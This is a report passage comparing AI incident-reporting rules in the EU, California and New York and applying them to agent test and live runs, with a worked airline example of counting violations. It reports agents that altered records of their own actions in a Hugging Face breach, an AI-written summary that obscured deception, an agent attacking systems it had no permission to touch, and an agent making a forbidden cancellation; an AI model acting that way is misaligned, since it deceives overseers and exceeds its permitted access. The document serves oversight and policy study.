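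Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 73 generally gives providers of high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, up to 15 days to report them, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. The limits are shorter for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. It sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report of an incident, depending on the harm. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, also called for an account of the events that led to the incident and an analysis of their root cause.

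Article 2 exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A simulated test in which the agent leaves the simulation and reaches a real company's computers does not clearly fall into either category.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law originally used the term "safety incident", but an amendment replaced it with California's term, "critical safety incident", and California's definition of that term. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

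Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
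- A model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of the ways the laws list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

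Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has come to harm. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but not other tests, such as an evaluation of hacking skills. The other three triggers have no exception for tests.

| Definition | Trigger | Do test runs count? | Who decides first? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | Actual harm | Yes | Whoever applies the definition | None |
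| OECD AI hazard | Plausible harm, including near misses | Yes | Whoever applies the definition | None |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights law | Mostly not before release | The company | "Without undue delay" for the most capable models; generally 15 days for high-risk systems |
| California critical safety incident | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Yes, except deception in tests designed to elicit it | The developer | 15 days |
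| New York critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | The developer | 72 hours |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in both states have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, while New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. So a developer can't delay a report in New York by leaving its investigation unfinished.

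In both states, the public can report incidents but rarely has access to the runs. So a regulator may hear only about events that the developer noticed and judged reportable.

California officials said the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's three harm-based triggers do not seem to apply, because public accounts describe no deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion. The deception trigger comes closer, since some of the agents altered records of their own actions. But they did this mostly in small tests, and the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law gives no measure of "materially", so careful readers could disagree about whether this trigger applies.

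Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that California should have adopted his broader earlier bill. In August, OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Three runs under the definitions

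The next table applies these definitions to three runs. The results are an interpretation of the wording, and a regulator or court could disagree.

The first run is the correct reply about Acadia National Park that an exact-match rule rejected. The second is the forbidden airline cancellation that an LLM judge passed, but here it takes place in a live booking system. In the third, an agent taking a cybersecurity test tries and fails to break into a real organisation's computers.

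| Definition | Correct reply in the wrong format | Forbidden cancellation | Failed attack during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | No | Probably, if the airline lost money | No, unless the attempt itself caused harm |
| OECD AI hazard | No | Yes, if it could have caused a loss but did not | Yes |
| EU serious incident | No | No | No |
| Critical safety incident (California and New York) | No | No | Only if the deception trigger applies |

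The Acadia run involves no task failure, policy violation or incident. The only error was in the scoring.

The cancellation is both a task failure and a policy violation. The customer got what they wanted, but the airline may have refunded a fare it did not owe. That loss could make it an incident under the OECD's definition, but one fare is not the "serious harm to property" that the EU's definition requires. Reaching California's $1 billion threshold would take more than three million lost fares of $300 each, all counted as a single incident.

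In Im's simulation, nobody could lose money. Some people would still call the run a hazard because the same agent might do the same thing for a real airline. Others would say a simulated booking cannot be a near miss. If a register counted each forbidden change as a hazard, anyone could add hundreds of entries by repeating the benchmark.

An agent might find the answer to its test by legitimate means and also try, but fail, to attack a system it had no permission to touch. A task score would record a pass, a policy review would find a violation, and the attack would count as a hazard under the OECD's definition. If the attack had succeeded and disrupted the organisation's work, it would probably be an incident. California's decision about Hugging Face suggests that even a successful attack may not require a report there.

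### How scoring errors affect each definition

False failures matter most when someone counts malfunctions. The OECD and EU definitions both include malfunctions only if they lead to harm. A company that ignored this condition and counted every recorded failure would include runs like the Acadia one. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, it would report 833 malfunctions, but 110 of those runs had succeeded.

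Compliance staff who read only the runs that an automated evaluator marks as failures will miss policy violations in the runs it wrongly passes. With Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge, they would have missed all but one of the confirmed forbidden changes. Native scoring caught all of these changes, but it needs a stored correct version, which does not exist for a real customer's request. To find violations in live runs, a company needs rules based on its policy, or people who read some of the runs recorded as passes.

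A definition based on harm can also miss dangerous behaviour even when every task score is correct. An agent that cancels a booking without checking its date harms nobody if the customer happens to qualify. An agent whose attack fails may not harm anyone either. The OECD's hazard category can cover both runs, but someone has to examine what the agent did, because the final result may look normal.

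The deception trigger also depends on evidence from within the run. A model that has misled its developer may still leave the database in the correct state, and its final message may repeat the deception. Reviewers need to read the action log and the model's written reasoning, and check whether the agent could have altered either. They cannot safely rely on an AI-written summary, which may obscure the deception, as one did in the Hugging Face investigation.

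### The information a report needs

California and New York ask for only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A regulator can use these to sort reports by urgency but not to check the developer's account of the cause.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and companies that deploy agents include more in each report and keep sensitive material for investigators who request it.

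| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with sensitive details removed | Every component's inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| AI system | Exact model and system version, public documentation, and settings such as random seeds | Training details, evaluation results and a log of changes |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | Attempted actions, returned data, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

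The full logs can change how an investigator explains an event. In Im's study, a safeguard blocked a legitimate order change. An investigator who saw only the block might blame the model's reasoning. A record of the exact text the safeguard received would show that the software had cut off the order's status, a fault that Ezell and colleagues would classify as a "system factor".

Companies may delete logs before anyone knows they matter. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records and found incidents dating from April. A similar search of customer runs kept for only 30 days would not have reached back that far. The longer retention period would not have applied to violations that the original evaluator missed.

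### What a published count should state

Readers can interpret a count only if they know how it was produced. The table gives an invented example in which an airline counts policy violations by its customer-service agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A booking change that the airline's policy forbade at the time, even if the agent later reversed it |
| Counting unit | One run, however many forbidden changes it contains |
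| Runs covered | All 40,000 customer runs from April to June, excluding tests |
| Evaluator | Version 2.3 of a program that compares booking changes with the policy |
| Raw count | 1,200 flagged runs (3.0%) |
| Human review | 300 flagged and 2,000 unflagged runs, chosen at random (about 6% of all runs) |
| Violations found by reviewers | 180 in the flagged runs and 20 in the unflagged runs |
| Corrected count | About 1,108 runs (2.8%), with a 95% interval of roughly 930 to 1,290 |
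| Events reported under a legal duty | 0 |

Reviewers confirmed 60% of the flags they checked, which implies 720 violations among the 1,200 flagged runs. They found violations in 1% of the unflagged runs they read, which implies another 388 among the remaining 38,800.

The raw and corrected counts are close only because the program's mistaken flags, about 480, nearly cancel the violations it missed, about 388. If the airline published only the raw count, readers could not tell this program from an accurate one. The corrected count depends on 20 violations found in a sample, and readers could not see how much it depends on them if the airline published that count alone.

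Readers need the definition and evaluator version to judge whether a change between two quarters could come from a new policy or program. They need the number of runs to calculate a rate, and the counting unit to know what that rate describes. The airline should also publish how often its reviewers agreed before discussion, because one reviewer may find nearly twice as many violations as another in the same runs, as happened with Im's annotators.

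The last row counts legally reportable events separately from policy violations. That count can be zero even when there are more than a thousand violations, because the violations may not have caused any harm that the law covers.

A register can provide most of these items, including its definition, unit, sources, cut-off date and the number of candidates it rejected, but usually not the number of runs. Kumar and colleagues, for example, kept 52 leads out of their statistics because they could not retrieve supporting evidence. They say that their catalogue cannot provide failure rates because they don't know how many agents were in use or how many runs those agents made.

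The first annual report from California's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's page for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. New York's annual reports start a year later and will contain anonymised and combined information. The New York State Senate's text does not require them to include the number of runs or explain how developers searched for incidents. If a state reports no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or developers decided that the events they found did not qualify.

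### Too many reports or too few

A needless report costs the regulator time, and a missed incident can leave people exposed to further harm. Let p be the probability that an event qualifies as an incident, c the cost of a needless report and L the cost of missing a real incident. The expected cost of reporting the event is (1 − p)·c, and the expected cost of staying silent is p·L. Reporting is cheaper when

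p > c / (c + L)

If missing an incident is 50 times as bad as handling a needless report, the threshold for reporting an event is a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) that it qualifies. It would then make sense to report even events that probably do not qualify.

The company that makes the decision faces different consequences. A report may lead to lawsuits or bad publicity for it, while much of the harm from an unreported incident may fall on other people. If the company's own c and L are equal, its threshold is 50%. Ezell and colleagues say that developers have poor incentives to share some findings and that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting.

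In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, which gives companies less reason to avoid reporting but prevents outsiders from checking the reports.

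Reporting too much can still do harm. The detector in the earlier rare-event example flagged 1,089 runs to find 90 incidents. If a company forwarded every flag and each took two hours to examine, a regulator would spend almost 2,200 hours on them, and urgent cases could wait behind false alarms. The extra reports could also expose more customers' personal data and make a company that searches carefully look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. The company could review the flags before reporting them, which would take it less work than the regulator because it already has the logs.

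For severe events, under-reporting seems the greater danger. An early report can warn victims who have not noticed a breach, as in two of Anthropic's cases, and prompt other developers to look for the same problem. Both states allow a developer to amend the report later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, says California will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents.

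The case for individual reports is weaker for routine policy violations and minor near misses. Regulators would learn more from a regular count like the airline's, along with detailed accounts of a few instructive cases. Aviation already uses near-miss reports in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's voluntary reporting system, which combines several reports of the same event into one record. NASA warns that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.
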